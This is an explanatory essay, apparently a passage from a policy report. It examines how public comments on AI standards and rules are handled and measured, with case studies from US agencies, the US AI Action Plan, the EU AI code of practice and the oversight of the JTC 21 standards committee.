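An organiser can ask people to confirm their comments through an emailed link, which stops the simplest ways of using other people's names. The organiser can also let people keep their names out of the published version, so that employees can comment without being exposed to their bosses. Email confirmation won't stop someone with thousands of accounts, but they gain little if the committee doesn't base its decisions on the number of comments.

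The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill by Clay Higgins of Louisiana, would require agencies to check as far as possible that a human submitted each comment. This would not stop a person from submitting a comment under someone else's name. The bill would also make agencies label mass comments, and let them publish one sample with the number of copies. This is a sensible way to handle duplicates, provided that somebody first reads what individual senders added, since one nurse in 5,000 may have inserted a paragraph about an alarm that failed on her ward.

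### When drafters judge objections to their own text

Even a perfectly sorted comment usually goes to the people who wrote the clause. They understand it best and know which other clauses a change would affect. But they may have spent two years negotiating it, and some of them work for companies that would have to pay for the change. Aida mentions a similar concern among some scholars, who think US agencies become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it.

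A better remedy than excluding everyone with an interest is a reviewer who took no part in the drafting. Exclusion isn't practical, since the Commission has already rejected conflict-of-interest rules that would remove every AI provider from the committee. The drafters would still decide on each comment. For each rejected comment, the reviewer would check whether the reply addresses the objection and gives evidence for any claim about cost or feasibility. If the reply falls short on either point, the reviewer would send it back and publish the reason. If the drafters rejected 300 comments, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person.

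The outside reviewer will need a technical adviser to understand the replies about some clauses, but a reply that nobody outside the working group can follow is probably a bad one. The standards body or a public funder should choose and pay the reviewer, who needs to be independent of the developers. Likewise, if a committee uses a developer's model to sort objections to a text that the developer's employees helped write, it should also run another company's model and compare the results.

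Europe already has an outside check, but it comes too early to show how drafters treat the public's comments. The Commission told JTC 21 in November 2025 that it would have all the standards it had requested assessed against the law before their public enquiries. Such checks can have a large effect. After the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft, the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. A second, shorter check after comment resolution would show how the comments were handled, and the Commission could ask for the completed table before it decides whether to cite the standard.

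## Testing whether comments changed the text

Counting comments, or even accepted comments, is a poor way to measure influence. Suppose a consumer group asks the drafters to widen a definition that they have already decided to widen. They will mark the comment "accepted" in the completed comment table, although it changed nothing. A developer whose employee wrote the clause may get everything it wants without sending any comments.

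A comment has influence if the final text differs from what the drafters would have written without it. Researchers can't read that hypothetical version, so they have to estimate its contents.

### Comparing drafts

The basic method needs the comments, the draft people commented on and the text that followed. It has four steps:

1. Split each comment into separate requests. Record who made each one, which clause it concerns, and whether it would make the text stricter, looser or just clearer. Coders should do this before they read the final text, so that the result can't affect how they read the comments.
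2. Compare the two texts clause by clause, and mark each clause as unchanged, reworded, changed in substance, dropped or new.
3. Score each request. For example, it could get 1 if the final text includes the whole change, 0.5 for part of it, 0 for nothing, and −1 if the text moved the other way. The invented tenants' association that asked for "people affected" and got "people directly affected" would score 0.5.
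4. Estimate how many of the changes would have come anyway, and subtract them.

The list of requests has to include the ones that failed, which campaigners sometimes leave out. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares companies' lobbying positions with the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus. This is a good way to find matches, but a company that asks for 100 things will probably get some of them by luck.

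The fourth step is the hardest. One option is to look at clauses nobody commented on. If half of those changed too, a change to a clause with comments is weak evidence of influence. Requests that arrived too late for the drafters to read may be an even better comparison. If 20% of the late requests and 50% of the punctual ones appear in the final text, commenting on time raised a request's chance of appearing there by about 30 percentage points, provided that both groups asked for similar things. Checking who else wanted the same change also helps. At JTC 21, the Commission's assessments could explain much of the rewriting.

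Researchers also need to separate small requests from large ones. The table shows how many requests the drafters of an invented standard accepted.

| Type of request | Developers | Consumer groups |
|---|---|---|
| Make the wording clearer | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Change a requirement | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| All requests | 26 of 40 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The drafters treated both groups alike, although the bottom row makes it look as if they favoured developers. Developers did better because they mostly asked for clearer wording, which real agencies also find easier to accept. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that US agencies made changes in response to more than half of the comments that only asked for clearer language, but to a much smaller share of substantive ones. The agencies answered legal objections in detail but rarely changed the policy because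 of them.

### US studies of who gets their way

Most research on the influence of comments concerns US federal agencies, because they publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules while other commenters didn't. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

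This is a fairly small number of rules, and the result doesn't show why businesses did better. Officials may have favoured them, or businesses may have sent more useful comments. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution, offers some support for the second explanation. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments that could influence the agency, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results*. They also dominated the informal meetings with officials. Even an agency that weighed every argument fairly would have heard mostly from industry.

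Mass campaigns don't seem to make up for this. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examined 1,049 campaigns of identical or nearly identical comments on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2017. The agency responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, although it cited them less often than other comments. But there was little consistency between what the campaigns wanted and what the rules contained. Campaigns might still work indirectly, through politicians. *Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, found that coalitions were more successful when they mobilised more members of Congress. But those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, which puts the public interest groups that run most of the campaigns at a disadvantage.

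The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gave researchers much more data. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, by Carpenter and colleagues, covers over 260,000 comments on rules under the act and identifies more than 6,000 organisations that lobbied on them. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, the researchers compared the proposed regulations with the final ones and added data on the organisations' wealth and political spending. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful in changing the content of the rules.

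Some of that success may not come from comments. Libgober (2023) used share prices to test whether firms gained from lobbying the Federal Reserve. Firms that met officials or sent comments did better than investors would normally have expected, by tens of billions of dollars in total. But when he compared these firms with their most similar competitors, only the meetings were associated with extra gains. Kimberly Krawiec read every comment and meeting log for the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' speculative trading. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, counts her work among a growing number of studies that found a bias towards regulated firms. Anyone who studies influence on a safety standard should therefore ask for the list of meetings as well as the comments.

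An official reply doesn't prove influence either. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which describes his study, adds that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court. A standards body could also write excellent replies to comments and leave its draft almost unchanged.

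### One obligation at a time

The studies so far mostly look at whole rules, which can contain hundreds of separate obligations, but a commenter may care about only one. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, therefore examined individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, in 36 selected EPA rules with 70,075 usable comments. They used software and a language model to extract the obligations from the proposed and final texts and match comments to the obligations they addressed. They then checked whether and how each proposed obligation had changed in the final text.

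Twenty-nine of the rules produced usable results. They had proposed 12,243 obligations, and comments addressed only 684 of them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

The difference of 17.5 percentage points may be an effect of the comments, or people may comment most on rules the agency is going to rewrite anyway. Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule and found that those with five or more commenters had 1.54 times the odds of revision. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the comments may have had a large effect or none.

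The figures also imply that at least 89% of the revised obligations had no matching comment. Officials could have changed these because of a White House review, a legal risk or their own second thoughts. But the method may miss some of the comments' influence. If a company complains that a whole rule is too expensive, the agency might respond with fifty small changes to clauses the company never mentioned.

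Opposition didn't clearly lead to more revision than support did. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality arises earlier, when people need the time and knowledge to find the obligation that affects them. This is plausible, but their evidence on organisations and individuals is weak. They had to infer who sent each comment from its title, and with a stricter method only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations had mostly organisational commenters.

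Their most useful warning is about software that compares drafts. A program judged the size of each change by how similar the old and new wording were. When it classed a change as editorial, human readers agreed only 17% to 20% of the time. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a program like this could miss an obligation being removed when "should" replaces "shall". People should therefore check every important change, even if a program has compared the drafts.

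### When the drafters are the commenters' colleagues

The method works for standards too, but the results may not apply to them, because EPA officials don't work for the companies they regulate, and they have to answer serious objections. On a standards committee, a company's expert may help judge a comment from a colleague.

A study of public comments can easily miss influence that came through drafting. Suppose a developer's employee drafts a list of reportable incidents exactly as the company wants it, and the developer sends no comments. A consumer group asks for 20 changes and gets five. The study would show five successes for the consumer group and none for the developer, although the developer decided most of what the list contains.

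To catch this kind of influence, a researcher has to start the comparison from the first working draft and record who proposed each clause. The researcher should also count wanting to keep a clause as a request, since people who don't comment may be satisfied with the text. JTC 21's confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from doing this. It could be done for the Model Context Protocol, whose proposals and discussions are public, or for a standard from the IETF. Even in those cases, colleagues may have settled some questions in private conversations.

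Grouping comments by nationality creates another error, because a company's branches can send the same request through several national bodies. The researcher should group such requests by employer or client, but can do so only if commenters disclose who they work for.

A committee willing to share its records could compare how often it accepts similar requests from organisations with and without an expert in the working group. If it accepted 60% from the first group and 30% from the second, newcomers would be at a disadvantage. The gap might come from favouritism, or insiders might know better which wording the committee can accept.

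### What happened to the comments on the US AI Action Plan

Consultations on AI policy have drawn far more comments than AI standards. In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what a national AI Action Plan should include. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. The plan came out on 23 July.

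About 755 of the responses came from organisations and academics, and individuals sent nearly all the rest, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all 10,068 responses. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". This last category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes individuals, trade associations and PepsiCo.

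The table draws on both analyses to compare some common requests with the plan.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI education and training | Universities, Amazon, Google and many others | Support for both |
| Expand energy supply for data centres | Many organisations | A larger grid and faster permits |
| Override or limit state AI laws | OpenAI and several investors | Agencies told to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
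| Address copyright in AI training | Nearly all the individuals, and numerous organisations | Nothing |
| Pass a national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Set guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations | No clear rules |

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts? Mapping Stakeholder Perspectives on AI*, compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals had worried more about AI's effects on people's lives, which the plan gave less space.

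This is good evidence that sending thousands of comments wasn't enough, but much weaker evidence that the companies' comments worked. President Trump had ordered the removal of "barriers" to AI leadership before anyone commented, and his administration had supported a moratorium on state AI laws. The plan might have looked almost the same if nobody had read the responses. The White House also made "woke AI" a priority, although only a few of the organisations had.

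Carvão and colleagues finished their paper before the plan appeared, so they couldn't test whether the comments influenced it. The timing also means that nobody could choose the paper's categories to fit the result. The think tank IFP launched a searchable database of recommendations about a week after the government published the responses. Researchers could use either the paper or the database to score which recommendations succeeded.

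### Other AI consultations

Governments can make such tests easier by explaining what they changed. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in three countries.

| Country and subject | Comments | What the government reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States, AI models with downloadable weights | 326, of which 74% came from individuals | That it had asked for comments, but not how they influenced its report |
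| Australia, responsible AI | 510 | A summary that linked concerns to government measures |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | 73 | That comments had improved the roadmap, without marking the changes |

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told the researchers that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant ones. That may be true, but a marked-up copy would have let people check.

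Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert advisory group on AI guardrails and explained how submissions had led it to do so, although the group operated only until September 2024.

California came closer to publishing what a researcher needs for this test. An expert group released a draft report on frontier AI in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises this feedback and explains how the group used it, but doesn't attribute individual points. Readers can therefore see what changed, but they can't compare how successful companies and charities were.

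A similar, smaller test is possible with NIST's draft on AI documentation. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for it to cover entire AI systems, but the July 2026 draft left them for later, so the request scores 0 so far.

Another approach is to study the evidence commenters cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* covers 2,664 comments on 40 US consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. So businesses didn't overwhelm officials with evidence, at least not through citations. But the study doesn't measure what officials did with the sources, and businesses may have made their best arguments in meetings.

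### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better case for tracing influence, because it had three public drafts and some of the lobbying papers leaked. It describes how developers can meet their AI Act duties on transparency, copyright and safety. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025). The experts chaired the working groups and controlled the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the legal deadline.

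Developers were a small minority of the participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the list for the model providers' workshops, so providers were less than a tenth of all the organisations. Google complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" them.

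This was correct as a head count, but the providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Everyone else submitted questions in advance to a website where participants voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during these meetings. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

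Meeting the developers separately made sense because the chairs needed to know whether companies could carry out the measures, and companies may speak more openly about their systems without their critics present. But the chairs could have held an early workshop for civil society too. The AI Office could also have circulated minutes of the provider workshops, as the investigation's sources say it had promised to do.

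AI developers could also have influenced the text through the consultants who supported the AI Office. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these consultants reviewed or summarised written feedback for the drafting. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Nobody has shown that this relationship affected a summary, but outsiders could check if they had the original comments.

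### Two provisions across the drafts

The clearest change in developers' favour concerned discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that it should become optional. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

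The request came before the change and matches it closely, which is fairly strong evidence of influence. But the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw were addressed to member states, and the investigation doesn't show how the request reached the chairs. The chairs may also have changed their reading of the law. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), attributes the change to a narrow interpretation of the Act, under which a systemic risk has to result from a model's most advanced capabilities. CDT considered this interpretation wrong because the Act mentions harmful bias as an example of a systemic risk.

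The final code didn't fully restore the duty. Every signatory with a model in the top category has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A signatory must therefore consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, but can conclude that it doesn't.

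A copyright provision on models that reproduce protected works moved the other way between the third draft and the final text. The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output, which authors' groups thought far too weak. The final version requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent a model from unlawfully reproducing its training material. A developer can still argue about what is proportionate, but it must have a safeguard in place, and showing effort is no longer enough.

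However, authors didn't win the copyright chapter as a whole. The third draft weakened a duty to check datasets obtained from others, and the final text dropped it. Whether authors or developers seem to have won therefore depends on whether one traces the clause on output or the one on datasets. Together, the two clauses show that the text moved in both directions, but scoring each side would require checking every request and every clause.

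### Complaints, signatures and the threat to stay out

Developers and their critics both thought the process had gone wrong. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Euronews reported that the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code in April 2025. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Members of the European Parliament complained that the early drafts favoured large technology companies and narrowed the law Parliament had agreed. They called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

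The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes", and they invited more. The Commission didn't reply to Corporate Europe Observatory before the investigation came out. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the final text when it appeared as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Her defense answers the complaint that the code was impractical, but not the complaint about unequal access. It also matters which stakeholders' needs she meant.

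The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* lists some of the signatories, which also included OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began", though it still feared that the code would slow AI development. This suggests that the text had moved in Google's direction, although the company also had reasons to be polite.

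Developers also had influence that comparing comments would not reveal. The code is voluntary, so it needed signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Tech Policy Press) that some people in the EU judged the code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let companies use a refusal to sign as leverage. A charity couldn't make a similar threat. The code could still succeed after Reporters Without Borders left.

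The threat of not signing had limits, because a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act and prove its compliance another way. Meta's refusal didn't stop the code. But the chairs had to guess how many refusals the Commission would tolerate, and an unwritten threat could have weakened a clause.

The duties behind the code have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could fine developers under the Act from August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, notes that industry participation significantly shaped the code and that the code leaves developers considerable discretion. The Act treats the code as a stopgap until harmonised standards exist. The Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the compromises of July 2025 may last for years.

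### Choosing a test

An organiser who wants to know whether comments matter can choose between several designs.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Count commenters | Who took part | Whether the text changed because of them |
| Compare requests with two drafts | Which requests match a change | What caused the change, or who shaped the first draft |
| Compare many rules | Whether some groups usually do better | Why a particular clause changed |
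| Study share prices | Whether investors thought a company gained | What charities or the public gained or lost |
| Use interviews and leaked papers | How a request may have reached the drafters | How typical the case is |
| Hide some commenters' names at random | Whether drafters judge a comment by its author | Influence through meetings or authorship |

The last design in the table is the only one that tests a cause directly, and a standards committee could try it cheaply. A secretary would remove the names and affiliations from a randomly chosen half of the comments before the drafters see them. If developers' comments succeed more often with names than without, the drafters are probably giving weight to the name.

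The committee would need a lot of comments, because with 100 developer comments in each half and an acceptance rate of around 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Drafters may also recognise a colleague's request from its wording, which would make the effect of names look smaller than it is. Several committees could combine their results for a larger sample. Even one committee would learn something if its members found they kept asking the secretary who sent a comment before deciding whether they agreed with it.

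## Checks that do not depend on comments

A committee could run that experiment, find that its drafters favour developers, and still publish the standard unchanged, so someone outside the committee needs the power to correct it. The table shows the main checks on a European standard, including two that JTC 21 lacks.

| Check | Who can start it | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of affiliations | The standards body, when experts register | The standards body | JTC 21 publishes none |
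| Conflict-of-interest rules | The standards body | The standards body | The Commission opposes applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21 |
| Review before citation | Nobody has to; it is automatic | The Commission | Ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | The Commission | Limited the legal effect of a machinery standard in 2015 |
| Appeal | National bodies; in Europe also the Annex III organisations | Senior boards of the standards bodies | ISO and IEC turned down four countries in 2008 |
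| Common specifications | The Commission | The Commission, after a vote by member states | In use for medical devices, none for AI |

An ordinary citizen can't start any of these. They would have to persuade a government or one of the funded groups to act, or complain to the European Ombudsman.

### The Commission's review

The Commission's review has had the clearest effect on AI standards so far, because it kept ISO/IEC 42001 from becoming the route to compliance with the AI Act's quality management rules. The two texts define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's usual definition, the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a company whose hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants could rate this as a small risk if it doesn't threaten the company's own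 goals, but under the Act's definition it would have to assess the harm to the applicants.

Large US companies had reportedly pushed for the ISO text, so this is good evidence that a public authority can overrule developers. Article 17 of the Act helped because it lists thirteen things a quality management system must include, and officials could check the standard against that list.

The February 2025 review of all the drafts is weaker evidence. The European Commission says the review showed JTC 21's experts the remaining gaps and clarified what officials expected. That is probably true, but the drafts and the officials' comments aren't public, so outsiders can't connect a comment with a changed clause.

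The final review will use the same checklist. It includes a rule that a standard shouldn't interpret the law, and another that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The second rule suits a toy or a lift better than a quality management system, which is largely about how a company works.

A vague law makes the review much less useful. For example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If JTC 21 wrote an easy accuracy test, officials would struggle to prove that it contradicted the Act, and they can't rewrite the test themselves.

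Staff from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act explain the law to the drafters and will later help assess the result. Five of the seven Commission officials registered as observers in JTC 21 come from that unit. This lets them spot problems early. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, it often found problems that led to rejections or further revisions late in the process. But officials who have advised a committee for years and want its overdue standards finished may be reluctant to reject its work. Someone who hadn't attended the meetings could lead the final assessment.

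### Formal objections and appeals

If the Commission cites a bad standard anyway, a member state or the European Parliament can object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. In 2015, after an objection, it restricted the citation of a standard on excavators and other earth-moving machinery. Manufacturers could still use the standard, but following its clause on driver visibility no longer gave them a presumption of conformity with the law's visibility rules.

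The Commission could do the same with an AI standard, withholding the presumption from one weak clause instead of sending the whole document back to a slow committee. EN 18286 has been open to such an objection since it was cited in October 2026. A charity that dislikes one of its clauses would probably find it easier to persuade one of 27 governments to object than to persuade a majority of Parliament.

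However, the institution that approved the standard also decides on objections to it, and the presumption stays in place until it does. The objector must show that the standard falls short of the law, and having asked for a better test and been ignored isn't enough.

Standards bodies handle appeals internally. The best-known case at ISO and IEC concerns Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft Word and Excel. In February 2008, national delegations met for five days to deal with about a thousand proposed responses to comments, and settled most of them by a paper vote without discussion. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed after the standard won approval. The technical boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals that August, and the standard was published in November.

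Four countries couldn't stop a standard backed by one large company, even with a serious complaint about how the meeting handled comments. The boards that judged the appeals consist of other national bodies, many of which had already voted for the text. An appeal is most likely to succeed when the committee broke a clear rule, such as by closing an enquiry early.

### Two court rulings on standards as law

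Courts can also get involved, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice changed what the Commission owes the public.

The first, from 2016, began with cracks in a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that swells, and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. It relied partly on the Commission's duty to keep the standards bodies under "detailed monitoring" and to check their final drafts.

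The Court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't bind a national court deciding whether the stone met the terms of a private contract, so a company that follows a harmonised standard can still lose a contract case. But the ruling didn't give anyone a right to take part in drafting, and it came years after the builder had poured the floors.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law and that these standards were part of it, so there was an overriding public interest in releasing them.

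The Commission accepts that it must now disclose standards that form part of EU law, so anyone should be able to request EN 18286 from it. But this right begins only when the Commission cites a standard, long after the last comment period. A consumer group in Germany can request the finished text for free, but it had to pay for the draft it could comment on.

Neither ruling settled whether the public may see minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission argues that these documents aren't law, so there can't be an overriding public interest of the kind the Court recognised. The European Ombudsman reads the 2024 ruling more cautiously. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Court hadn't taken a position on such documents. Someone could ask a court to decide, but would first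 have to overcome the Commission's claim that it doesn't hold the documents.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025 centred on minutes and member lists. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests on the committees. It suggested rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

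The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked thirteen questions and requested documents for inspection, including the results of any interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their employers. She noted that AI standards involve both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about protecting people's rights. She also found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it wasn't responsible for the process or its outcomes.

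The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after her deadline. It now accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the final drafts, but not for their technical content. It listed several improvements it said it had made after the James Elliott ruling, but one of them, its handbook on standardisation, dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

The Commission's main argument against opening up the committee was that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. This is correct, but it doesn't follow that the public has little interest in the draft. A bill before the European Parliament isn't law either, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament couldn't refuse to release papers from ongoing negotiations over a bill just because the papers were unfinished. The Commission can answer that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations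 that sell their texts, while Parliament is a legislature. That is a better argument for protecting the full drafts than for keeping the members' employers secret. The Commission said it would have to assess how disclosing the membership would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales of a standard.

The Commission's second argument was that its expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would shut AI providers, and their expertise, out of JTC 21. That would be a serious loss, but the 2016 rules are more flexible than the Commission suggested. They distinguish between people appointed as independent individuals, who must be free of conflicts, and organisations such as companies and charities, which can be members in their own name without claiming to be neutral. JTC 21 could copy this distinction. Microsoft's engineers would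 stay on the committee as representatives of Microsoft, and a consultant would have to name any clients with a stake in the text or confirm that there were none.

A standards committee could also use narrower rules for particular decisions. NICE, which writes guidelines for doctors in England, usually keeps committee members with a direct financial interest in a topic out of the decision on it, though they may answer questions first. At JTC 21, an expert could explain why a clause is difficult for their employer and then leave the others to decide on the employer's comment. If nearly everyone had an interest, too few people would be left to decide, and the committee would need an outside reviewer.

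Anjinho praised the Commission's detailed reply in April but thought important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has legal tools to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in designing any measure that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

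These suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private. She found that the Commission, which doesn't run JTC 21, did its own job acceptably, but that doesn't mean JTC 21 is balanced or open.

The inquiry was also too slow to affect EN 18286. Corporate Europe Observatory complained 106 days before the public enquiry opened, and the decision came 42 days after the Commission cited the finished standard. The standards on risk management, human oversight and other subjects are still open, so the suggestions could help with those if the Commission acts quickly.

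The Commission's best opportunity is probably the next standardisation request, once the current one expires in February. It could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish each expert's employer or main clients, or at least to include a breakdown in their six-monthly reports and let the Commission publish it. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but they would risk losing the work to the Commission.

### Common specifications

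The Commission can do that work itself by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules that replace missing or inadequate harmonised standards. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this if, for example, CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected soon.

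A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Otherwise it must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so a strict specification is hard to avoid. The Commission already uses common specifications for some medical devices and, since 2022, for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses.

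JTC 21 has missed two deadlines, but in February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning any common specifications for AI. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. Because the Commission is so reluctant to adopt common specifications, the threat of them probably puts little pressure on the drafters.

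In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards that would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a back-up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would also give standards bodies new duties on transparency and participation, and give the public free access to standards developed under EU law.

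The proposal would also let companies use "interim outputs" to support their claim to comply with the law. If these include unfinished standards, the Commission will find it harder to argue that drafts have no legal effect and can stay private. Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal, so groups that want drafts published at the same time can ask for an amendment. Lobbying has already begun. On 3 December, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three organisations for small firms welcomed the proposal's objectives but asked for stronger representation.

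### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and the consultant Patricia Shaw want common specifications to be more than a back-up. They propose two separate routes, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*:

- Standards bodies would keep writing standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety protection.
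- The Commission would lead an open, participatory process to write common specifications where people's interests conflict directly with a provider's, or where the right protection is politically disputed.

Yeung considers the standards for high-risk AI a good example of the second kind. Under this proposal, a committee of engineers wouldn't have to decide how many women belong on a shortlist. The drafting would also begin in public, so outsiders could challenge a definition before other clauses depended on it.

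Deciding which standards belong on which route is difficult. Logging looks technical, but if a system doesn't record why it rejected a job applicant, the applicant may never be able to prove discrimination. Under a broad reading, almost every AI Act standard would go to the Commission, but under a narrow one, developers could describe a disputed choice as a technical detail and keep it in the committee. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria and procedures need more work.

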